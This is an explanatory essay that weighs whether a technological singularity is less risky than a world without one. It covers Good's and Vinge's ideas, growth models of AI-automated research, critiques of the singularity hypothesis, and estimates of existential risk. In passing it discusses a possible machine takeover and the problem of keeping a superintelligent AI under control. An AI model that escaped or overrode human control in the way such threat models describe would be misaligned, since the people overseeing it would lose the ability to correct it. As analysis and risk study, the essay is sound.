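# Is the technological singularity less risky than a world without it?

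## What is the singularity, and what would count as a world without it?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology produces minds that surpass human beings in every intellectual respect, after which people can no longer foresee what will happen. The minds might be artificial or belong to people with technologically enhanced brains. Writers disagree about whether the event will happen and, more sharply, about whether anyone should hope for it. Some think it could save humanity from dangers it cannot handle alone, such as nuclear war. Others expect it to kill everyone. The British statistician I. J. Good, whose argument is the starting point for most later discussion, held the first view in the 1960s and the second in 1998.

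### Good's machine and Vinge's singularity

Good had worked on German ciphers with Alan Turing during the Second World War and had seen early computers help to win it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, opens by declaring that the survival of man "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good defined such a machine as one that can far outdo any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent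 machine within the twentieth century.

The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote this passage usually leave out its proviso that the machine is the last invention anyone need make only if it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good did not claim to know how to control it himself. Barrat also found a 1998 biographical note in which Good suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in his opening sentence, because international competition would prevent people from stopping a machine takeover. This reversal doesn't affect any step of Good's argument, which is only about how capable the machines become, not what they would do with that capability.

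Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, made "the Singularity" famous. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion column in the magazine *Omni* as his first printed piece on it. Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge described four routes to such intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces that bind people closely to machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) kept to those dates, the later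 of which is about four years away.

Vinge's later definition is more useful for comparing futures. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) defined the singularity as the point at which we "create (or become)" creatures superior to humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, with events beyond it "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". Because it includes the words "or become", the definition covers enhanced humans as well as machines.

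Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explained the word "singularity" with two analogies. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, though nothing there has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word about technology in the 1950s, but Vinge thought he meant ordinary progress that keeps speeding up. For Vinge, superhuman minds were the essence of the singularity. Without them, he thought, the world would only pile up technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

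### Three ideas under one name

People use "singularity" for at least three ideas: minds greater than ours, progress that accelerates itself, and a limit to prediction. Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the dangers of AI, complained that people often conflate them and sorted the discussion into three schools. The first, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology advances along smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict roughly when machines will cross a given threshold. Vinge's school holds that smarter-than-human minds will make the future qualitatively stranger. Good's school, in which Yudkowsky placed himself, holds that intelligence that improves intelligence sets off a runaway process, like a nuclear chain reaction in which each fission triggers more than one other.

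The three support each other in their mild forms but contradict each other in their strong forms. Someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending today's computing trend past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts Vinge, because he is trying to outguess a mind smarter than his own. He also contradicts Good, because progress driven by such minds would no longer follow the old trend.

The limit to prediction is the most difficult idea here. In a 1995 interview in the records of Elon University, Vinge called things beyond the singularity "completely unknowable", but in 2005 he said only that they are less knowable than what came before. If the strong version were right, nobody could call the singularity safer or more dangerous than anything else, and his own judgement that it might be catastrophic would have no basis. The weaker version still allows people to argue about the risk,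 just as a chess player who cannot predict a computer's next move can still predict, with some confidence, that he will lose.

The other two ideas also come apart. Human researchers might reach superhuman AI through decades of ordinary work, with no runaway at all. Or AI might speed up AI research for a few years and then stall, short of surpassing people at everything. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms for a rapid rise to superintelligence through successive generations of smarter systems. For weighing risks it is better to keep them separate. An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The explosion is one road to superintelligence,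 and a world could arrive by another. (Even "explosion" has subdivisions: Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes them by whether AI must improve software alone, chip technology as well, or the manufacture of chips too.)

### Four ways to have no singularity

A non-singularity trajectory is any long-run future in which superintelligence never arrives or is delayed by decades or more. The world could end up on such a trajectory in four ways.

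Superhuman minds may be technically out of reach. Vinge took this seriously in 1993, citing the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who both argued against thinking machines. Searle's argument is about whether a machine could understand anything, so it is only loosely relevant to the singularity, because a machine that understood nothing might still design better chips than any engineer. Vinge also reported that participants at a 1992 workshop disagreed about hardware. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most scientists believed, in which case the computers might have been ten billion times too weak.

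AI might instead advance a long way and then level off. In 2005 Vinge suggested, half-jokingly, that the maximum possible effectiveness of software may grow only as the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware it runs on. Every tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount to what programs can do. Going from a million times today's computing power to ten million would help only as much as going from ten times to a hundred, and would cost far more. Hardware makers would eventually lose their customers because nobody could make use of better machines. Such a world could have impressive AI without a singularity. People living in it would find it hard to tell whether progress had ended or only paused for a long time.

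People might also hold the technology back on purpose. Vinge thought this hopeless. He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that outlawing it only ensures that someone else gets there first, even if every government understands and fears the threat. But a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, discussed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), calls for a global ban on advanced AI under a treaty of unlimited duration. Bostrom notes that even they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Such a ban would keep the world on a non-singularity trajectory while it held, but perhaps not afterward.

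Finally, a catastrophe may come first and prevent the singularity. Vinge listed this possibility in 2005 beside the failure of software, and thought that in the short term humans were their own worst enemies. Suppose a nuclear war in 2035 destroys a civilisation that would have built superintelligence in 2045. That history contains a disaster and no singularity, so a simple tally would count the war as a danger of worlds without one. But pursuing superintelligence would not have prevented the war, because superintelligence would have arrived ten years too late. A disaster counts against a world without superintelligence only if superintelligence would have arrived in time and prevented it.

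### Soft and hard takeoff

The transition to superhuman intelligence counts as a singularity even if it is slow. Vinge called it a soft takeoff if it takes years, and people might still argue afterwards about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff would take a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours", and give no obvious warning. In an essay that Gizmodo excerpted, he argued that a hard takeoff is possible because malicious software such as the Slammer worm can spread very quickly, and because humans changed the world orders of magnitude faster than other animals could. These analogies show that new kinds of agent or program can outpace earlier ones, but the figure of 100 hours is still a guess.

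The two kinds of takeoff differ in speed, but both lead to superintelligence. A slower path, on which the world gets there over years or decades without a rapid intelligence explosion, is therefore distinct from a non-singularity trajectory. This distinction is easy to miss in arguments about "slowing AI down". Two people may both support a five-year pause, one to prepare for superintelligence and the other in the hope that it never comes. The second person will want to renew the pause when it runs out. To anyone now middle-aged, a delay of many decades can seem much the same as superintelligence never arriving, but AI keeps advancing towards superintelligence on the slower path and does not on a non-singularity trajectory.

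### What "less risky" can mean

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who must decide whether to have bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small risk of dying each day that adds up over time. The operation could kill the patient, but if all goes well it will add many years of better health. Whether and when to operate depends partly on whether a more skilful surgeon will be available next month.

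The untreated disease is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as one remains in a given condition. The surgery is a transition risk, which one faces once, in passing from one condition to another. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom, who first called transition risk "step risk". Its example of a state risk is an asteroid strike, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. Delay always adds to state risk. It reduces transition risk if the surgeons use the time to learn, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

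Bostrom concludes from this that nobody can choose a risk-free baseline, and he is surely right. But the comparison with a patient facing surgery fits individuals better than the species. About 170,000 people die every day, and ageing alone would eventually kill everyone now alive, so each of us does have a fatal disease. People dispute whether humanity has one. A patient also decides only for himself, whereas whoever launches superintelligence decides for everybody. Bostrom concedes another simplification, that there may be no single launch, only a long series of advances and deployments. People might then have to live in the transition itself for years.

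Any claim that one course is less risky than another must therefore specify three things, and the period is the one people most often leave out. Suppose, for illustration, that the background hazard, the yearly probability of catastrophe from everything other than superintelligence, is 0.1 per cent. The cumulative risk is then about 1 per cent over ten years, 9.5 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. Suppose also that a single gamble with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would remove this hazard for good. Waiting looks much safer than the gamble over the next decade, but the two risks are equal at about 105 years, and the gamble looks better over any longer period.

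A comparison of risks must also specify the harm. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* gives Bostrom's 2002 definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. An existential catastrophe can therefore leave survivors, but a collapse from which civilisation recovers would not qualify, however many people it killed. The ordinary deaths of individuals matter most on a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist. On an impersonal view possible future people count too, so humanity's survival outweighs most delays. The impersonal view would probably favour a policy that postponed superintelligence by fifty years and halved the chance that it causes extinction. Under that policy, though, many people over forty would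 lose whatever hope they had of medicine that could greatly extend their lives.

The comparison also depends on what the alternative to a singularity is. A hard takeoff might be more dangerous than a permanent standstill, and a soft takeoff might be less dangerous. The reason for the standstill matters too. If the software never worked, rival governments would have nothing to race for, but under a ban the technology would still be worth pursuing and somebody may try to build it.

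### The two claims

Vinge claims that the singularity is the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. The other claim is that avoiding a rapid intelligence explosion lowers the risk of catastrophe.

Vinge claimed that the singularity is the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, which does not show that it is the safer course. In an invented example, there is a 50 per cent chance of a singularity that ends in disaster, 25 per cent of one that goes well, 10 per cent of disaster without a singularity, and 15 per cent of avoiding both. The singularity is then the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, at 25 per cent against 15, but it ends in disaster two times in three, compared with two times in five for worlds without it. Concluding that the singularity is safer would require a further premise about how dangerous each kind of world is in itself.

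The two claims are compatible, because one compares having a singularity with having none, and the other compares a fast approach with the alternatives. Vinge came close to holding both in 2005. He called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon and saw many reasons for hope if it came as a soft takeoff, but he headed his remarks on a hard takeoff "Hard takeoff as a Very Bad Thing".

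## How could an intelligence explosion happen, and how likely is one?

An intelligence explosion might not follow once a machine can design better machines, although I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would. Each machine could be a better designer than the last, but each improvement could also be harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on whether the machines' design ability grows faster than the difficulty of improving them. Economists and AI researchers can now state this question fairly precisely, but they have little data to answer it.

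### Round the loop

In one cycle of the loop, AI systems do research by writing code, running experiments and looking for cheaper ways to train models. This produces a model that is better or needs less computing power to run, and the developer uses it for the next round of research. Each copy of a better model gets more done, while a more efficient model lets the same computers run more copies. Either way, the effective research workforce grows without the company hiring anyone.

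That workforce could number 20 million at a single company, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose more than twenty authors include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes). On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Counting 500,000 tokens as a day's work gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. If that token count is wrong by a factor of ten, the number could be anywhere from 2 to 200 million. The estimate also makes the strong assumption that AI as good as an expert human will need no more computing power than today's models. The AI researchers would also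 have to share one company's computers for their experiments.

AI can speed up progress in both chips and software. Chip factories take years to build, but a developer can deploy an improved model almost immediately. Most recent research is therefore about whether software progress alone could cause an intelligence explosion.

### The growth equation

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists often use. Let A stand for the capability of AI systems. Its rate of improvement is proportional to A raised to some power p:

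dA/dt = k × A^p

(Ord's own letter for the exponent is r, which other authors use for a different quantity.) The exponent comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, in which L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Lambda (λ) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because they repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Beta (β) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers achieves a smaller percentage improvement each year as A rises.

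If AI does all the research, the number of researchers is the available computing power multiplied by A, which measures how efficiently AI uses that power. With computing power fixed, substituting this for L gives A^λ × A^(1−β), so p = 1 + λ − β. When λ is larger than β, p is above 1, and the growing workforce more than makes up for new ideas getting harder to find.

Take a first doubling of six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before it.

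| p | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.71 | about 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | about 15 years |

At p = 1.5 the doublings take 6 months, then 4.2, 3, 2.1 and so on. Their total never passes about 20.5 months, however many you add, so in the equation A becomes infinite at that date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this literally. Researchers expect the equation to stop fitting at some earlier point. The bottom row is just as important, because AI does all the research there too, yet progress slows down.

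With A defined as efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of researchers who are no more intelligent than the first ones. Ord calls this a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Nobody has a good equation for that, partly because there is no agreed way to quantify intelligence.

### The time each trip takes

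Ord's main objection to this sort of model is that it treats improvement as continuous, with every gain feeding back immediately. In practice, somebody has to build and train the next system before it can help. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some positive minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A cannot become infinite by then, however large p is.

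Suppose p is still 1.5, but gains arrive only at the end of each six-month trip, and the first trip doubles A. At 20.5 months, when the smooth curve goes vertical, the developer has finished three trips and A is about 15 times its starting value. After six trips, or three years, it is about 21,000 times that value. Growth in steps has no vertical asymptote, but the difference would probably not matter to people living through those three years.

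A vertical asymptote requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero, fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. AI researchers that run on chips take two years to double the speed of those chips. Running on the faster chips, they take one year for the next doubling and six months for the one after, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if successive generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote.

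Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI can redesign the software wrapped around it in seconds, but improving pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months, and developing a successor to today's best chip-printing technology could take decades. The very short loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while automation shortens the loop, then settle into faster but steady exponential growth, and eventually level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

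### What research effort has returned

Chan and colleagues compare λ with β in AI research using the "returns to research effort", r, which they define as λ divided by β, so r is above 1 if λ is larger than β. In steady growth, r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research effort. Ord's exponent, p, passes 1 at the same point as r, but the two otherwise differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, r is 2 and p is only 1.3.

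The economic evidence comes mainly from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on AI progress and took the number of people publishing in each field as a proxy for research labour. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Across the subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that software improvements currently double training efficiency every 4.5 months. With these values, each later doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before, and after roughly 17 months progress would be ten times faster than today.

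The range of 1.2 to 1.9 is less certain than it looks. The 90 per cent credible intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.1, from 0.38 to 2.7 and from 1.07 to 3.2, so only one excludes values below 1, at which progress would fade. The average λ of 1.40 is also odd. Ord puts λ at 1 or less, because duplication can only make extra researchers less productive. A higher value may mean that some of the gains attributed to researchers came from elsewhere, possibly from computing power, which grew rapidly over the same years. Chan and colleagues warn that this would bias r upwards. Keeping their average r but setting λ to 1 lengthens the 17 months only to about 23, but the estimate would not hold if r were below 1.

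### What could slow the loop

Training time is the friction that most directly affects the 17-month figure. On the same assumptions, A becomes infinite at 19 months, so the tenfold speed-up comes just when Ord's objection is strongest. Efficiency would by then be doubling every two weeks, while a large training run can take three months or more. If each generation still took three months, every new model would have to be about a hundred times as efficient as the last to keep that pace. Developers can improve an existing model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, which would shorten the loop, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

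The researchers also need computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available imply that software alone cannot produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms don't help in that case, because they reduce the computing needed for experiments and for training runs by the same factor. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, computing power may not hold them back much. How large the experiments need to be is perhaps the most important open question in the subject, and the companies hold most of the data that could settle it.

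Data could also run short, because the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have addressed this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. Much AI research allows the same method, since an agent can change a training program and see whether it runs faster. Most biology research does not, because checking an answer may require a slow laboratory experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. AI could rapidly get better at optimising AI while improving much more slowly at everything else, which would be an intelligence explosion of a sort but not yet a singularity.

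Some research tasks may resist automation. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by only about half, and progress then stalls until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. Tom Davidson and co-authors have shown that, in a model with both software and hardware, fast enough automation can in principle overcome such bottlenecks. No one has measured which tasks will take longest to automate or how much they would slow everything else.

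### Where the loop stands now

Chan and colleagues' calculation begins once AI does all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues consider the present, when AI does part of it. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed, and tentatively conclude that it would not.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double the productivity of AI research, a gain of about 15 per cent per point. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply that productivity has risen by roughly 9 per cent per point since coding agents arrived. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research productivity by about half, and any acceleration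 fades unless the companies keep adding staff and chips.

The 15 per cent threshold rests on the assumption that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, so that doubling the effort doubles the efficiency. (Tripling every year is slower than the 4.5-month doubling that Chan and colleagues start from. At the slower starting pace, their tenfold speed-up would take about 29 months.) If doubling the effort gave 1.9 doublings of efficiency, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent and the loop would already be past it. That substitution isn't quite fair, because Ho and Whitfill's 1.9 refers to labour alone while Cunningham and colleagues also count computing power, but it shows how narrow the margin is. Cunningham and colleagues call their result a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think that the return from each point has been rising.

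Two of the co-authors published a note through METR, an organisation that measures what frontier AI systems can do. METR (2026) lists reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, finds overwhelming evidence for none of them, and concludes that an extended and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. The note also criticises the use of "recursive self-improvement" for anything from the slightest feedback to fully autonomous development. Two people can therefore disagree about whether it has begun and both be right, because they are using the term differently.

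Anthropic has published more than most companies about its own use of AI. In *When AI builds itself*, it says its staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit entire files. According to company figures quoted by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

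This evidence is hard to convert into a rate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that productivity rose only about fourfold in the company's own assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model. Technical workers whom METR surveyed put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times. When code takes less effort to write, people write more of it, including code that was not worth writing before. Even if productivity did rise fourfold, models might not improve four times as fast, because engineers may still have to wait for experiments to finish. The trend is clearly upward, but GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

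### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at them, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The 14 core questions covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether participants expected an intelligence explosion, which milestones would signal one, what companies would do with such systems, and what risks and remedies participants saw.

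Seventeen of the 25 participants described much the same route, from coding assistants to agents that handle parts of a project and then to systems that run whole research cycles. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Sixteen participants voiced some technical doubt about explosive growth, but only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. A PhD student pointed out that most ideas are mediocre and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the few valuable ones. The student thought models tend to learn what is typical.

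It is hard to know how much weight the split deserves. Company researchers have watched progress from close up, but they also work for firms that want to impress investors. Academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", as one participant put it. The sample was also not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited ten of the 25 participants through referrals and professional contacts. They defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth that becomes self-sustaining. On Ord's equation, that could mean a steady p of 1, so participants who agreed with one another may have been picturing very different speeds. The interviews also took place before most of the automation that Anthropic reports.

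### Thorstad's case against

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that AI may approach human intelligence but disputes the claim that its intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often flattens out. For example, a 1960 model that fitted world population growth to a hyperbola implied that the population would become infinite in 2026.

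Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies won more than forty approvals per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. He adds that AI researchers could not escape this, because the problems themselves get harder, no matter who or what works on them.

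He is right about that, but the growth equation already includes it as β, and his semiconductor example better supports the other side. Over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or about 21 times. Research productivity fell eighteenfold, so keeping up that pace took about eighteen times the research effort, which is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistors. The effort includes capital as well as labour, so extra researchers alone would have achieved less, and transistors do not do research. Still, research productivity can fall a long way while returns to effort stay well above 1.

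Another of his reasons is that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the remaining tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. This is a strong reason to doubt that intelligence would grow at an ever faster rate, but a much weaker reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, since AI progress at ten times today's pace would surely qualify as one.

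Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings. Ord's discussion of measurement provides an answer. Elo ratings, the usual scale for both games, are logarithms of an underlying measure of playing strength, so when a program's rating climbs steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither ratings nor odds are obviously the right scale, so we can't tell from the ratings whether progress is slow or fast.

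Nobody disputes his point about physical limits. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1. The disagreement is about how far AI can advance before that happens.

Thorstad's strongest objection is to Chalmers's use of Alan Turing as evidence. Turing was somewhat better at design than the average person, yet he helped to produce the computer, while the average person produced nothing comparable. Chalmers took this to suggest that small gains in ability bring large gains in what one can design. Thorstad replies that a single moment from the early days of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made, cannot show that such gains will continue through many rounds of self-improvement. Ho and Whitfill's estimates draw on far more data, but they too describe only the past. Ord reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. He argues that no measurement over a limited period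 can confirm or exclude explosive growth, because it depends on how returns change over the entire future.

A burst of much faster progress is therefore better supported than a runaway that continues all the way to superintelligence. The tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues describe requires returns to stay above 1 for about eight and a half doublings, which would make AI software about 360 times better. Human researchers have already found improvements on that scale. By one measure from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Those gains took seven years and came while the supply of chips was growing fast. A software explosion would require nearly as much further improvement in a year or two, with roughly the chips available at the start.

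## What dangers remain without a singularity, and would a singularity remove them?

If AI progress fades before it reaches superintelligence, the world's other dangers stay in place. Governments will still have nuclear weapons, and laboratories will still be able to make viruses deadlier. Some people conclude that the singularity, whatever its own dangers, is the safer outcome. Their argument has four premises:

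1. A world without superintelligence faces state risks such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.
2. These risks persist, so the chance of escaping all of them shrinks with every century.
3. Superintelligence would reduce them sharply and for good.
4. The one-off danger of creating superintelligence is smaller than the danger that would otherwise build up.

It follows that, over a long enough period, a world with superintelligence is less likely to end in catastrophe. Hardly anyone denies that the state risks exist, but people disagree about how large they are, whether they will stay at their present level, and whether superintelligence would lower them.

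### The dangers Vinge feared

In his 2007 talk, Vinge mostly described futures that people might survive, but he warned that without a singularity humanity's chances of surviving the century might become more doubtful. He was especially worried about a return to mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. He thought people were so frightened of nuclear terrorism that they tended to ignore how narrowly the world avoided nuclear war between 1970 and 1990, when the superpowers could have fired tens of thousands of warheads within days, perhaps without any politician deciding to start a war. He found it very plausible that rival powers would return to such a standoff and that environmental stress would then make it deadly. In summarizing the talk, the host added that a singularity might have cured that stress.

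Vinge doubted the nuclear winter claims of the 1980s, though he thought the effects of an all-out nuclear war were very uncertain. He also thought those effects tended to get worse over time, because military planners keep raising the level of damage they consider acceptable, and very clever people with enormous resources work to make greater destruction possible.

He also asked how soon technology would give "irritable individuals the power to kill us all". Deterrence would do little to stop them. It works on governments because they have cities to lose and an enemy can find them, but an angry person working alone in a laboratory may have nothing comparable to lose and may be impossible to find.

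His last worry was that humanity has only one history to learn from. Doctors learned a great deal about heart disease by following thousands of residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, for decades, but nobody can follow thousands of civilisations. For example, if the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent, the world would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of getting through 80 years without one. At 0.1 per cent a year, the figure is 92 per cent. Since a tenfold lower risk makes survival only about twice as likely, we can infer little from our survival about which risk we were running.

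### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) turned the worry about individuals into a general claim about technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

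Bostrom's main example is a history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, but Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass would have been enough. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government closed the physics departments, some of the dismissed researchers would guess the reason. After bombs had destroyed a few cities, governments would confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants and execute offenders on the spot. Bostrom considers this the optimistic version, because in the pessimistic one society falls apart until nobody can assemble a bomb.

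Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably detect and stop every small group that plans something terrible, and the world has no dependable way to solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from many disasters of that size, so devastation need not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom doesn't claim that the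 hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The danger of a weapon depends as much on how easy it is to make as on how destructive it is. Suppose one person in a hundred million would use a civilisation-destroying weapon if they could. If only a thousand specialists can make it, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 1 in 100,000. If a billion people can make it, about ten of them would use it.

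The urn supports the case for the singularity less than it may seem to. Nuclear war is a danger every year that the weapons exist, but the chance of drawing a black ball depends on how many balls people draw, which depends on how fast they invent things. A world whose science had stagnated would draw few. If a singularity fitted a century of research into ten years, people would draw a century's worth of balls in that time and have far less time to react to each.

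Bostrom's general remedy is far stronger policing and global governance, and he thinks that in some scenarios worldwide surveillance would have to be in place before the dangerous invention. Superintelligence could make this easier, but his definition doesn't require it. He also suggests narrower measures that governments could take now, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine.

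### How large are the risks?

The best-known estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years come from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord repeats several of them in his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*: 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war, 1 in 30 for pandemics, and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours. Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* quotes two more from the book, 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks and 1 in 6 for all risks combined.

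These figures are one philosopher's judgement. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that he asked readers not to treat them as completely objective or precise, because he meant only to convey the right order of magnitude. Other estimates are higher. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50 per cent chance of collapsing by 2100, and participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by then. Collapse and extinction are different outcomes, and no one can check any of these numbers against past cases.

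By 2024 Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the risks from pandemics and AI had moved in no clear direction. He gave no new estimates because he had usually rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed that much.

The news on climate was good in two ways. Emissions were heading between the lower two of the four standard scenarios, well below the worst one, on which many of the direst predictions rest. The UN's climate panel had also narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The narrower range makes very mild warming less likely too, but much of the existential risk came from the top of the range.

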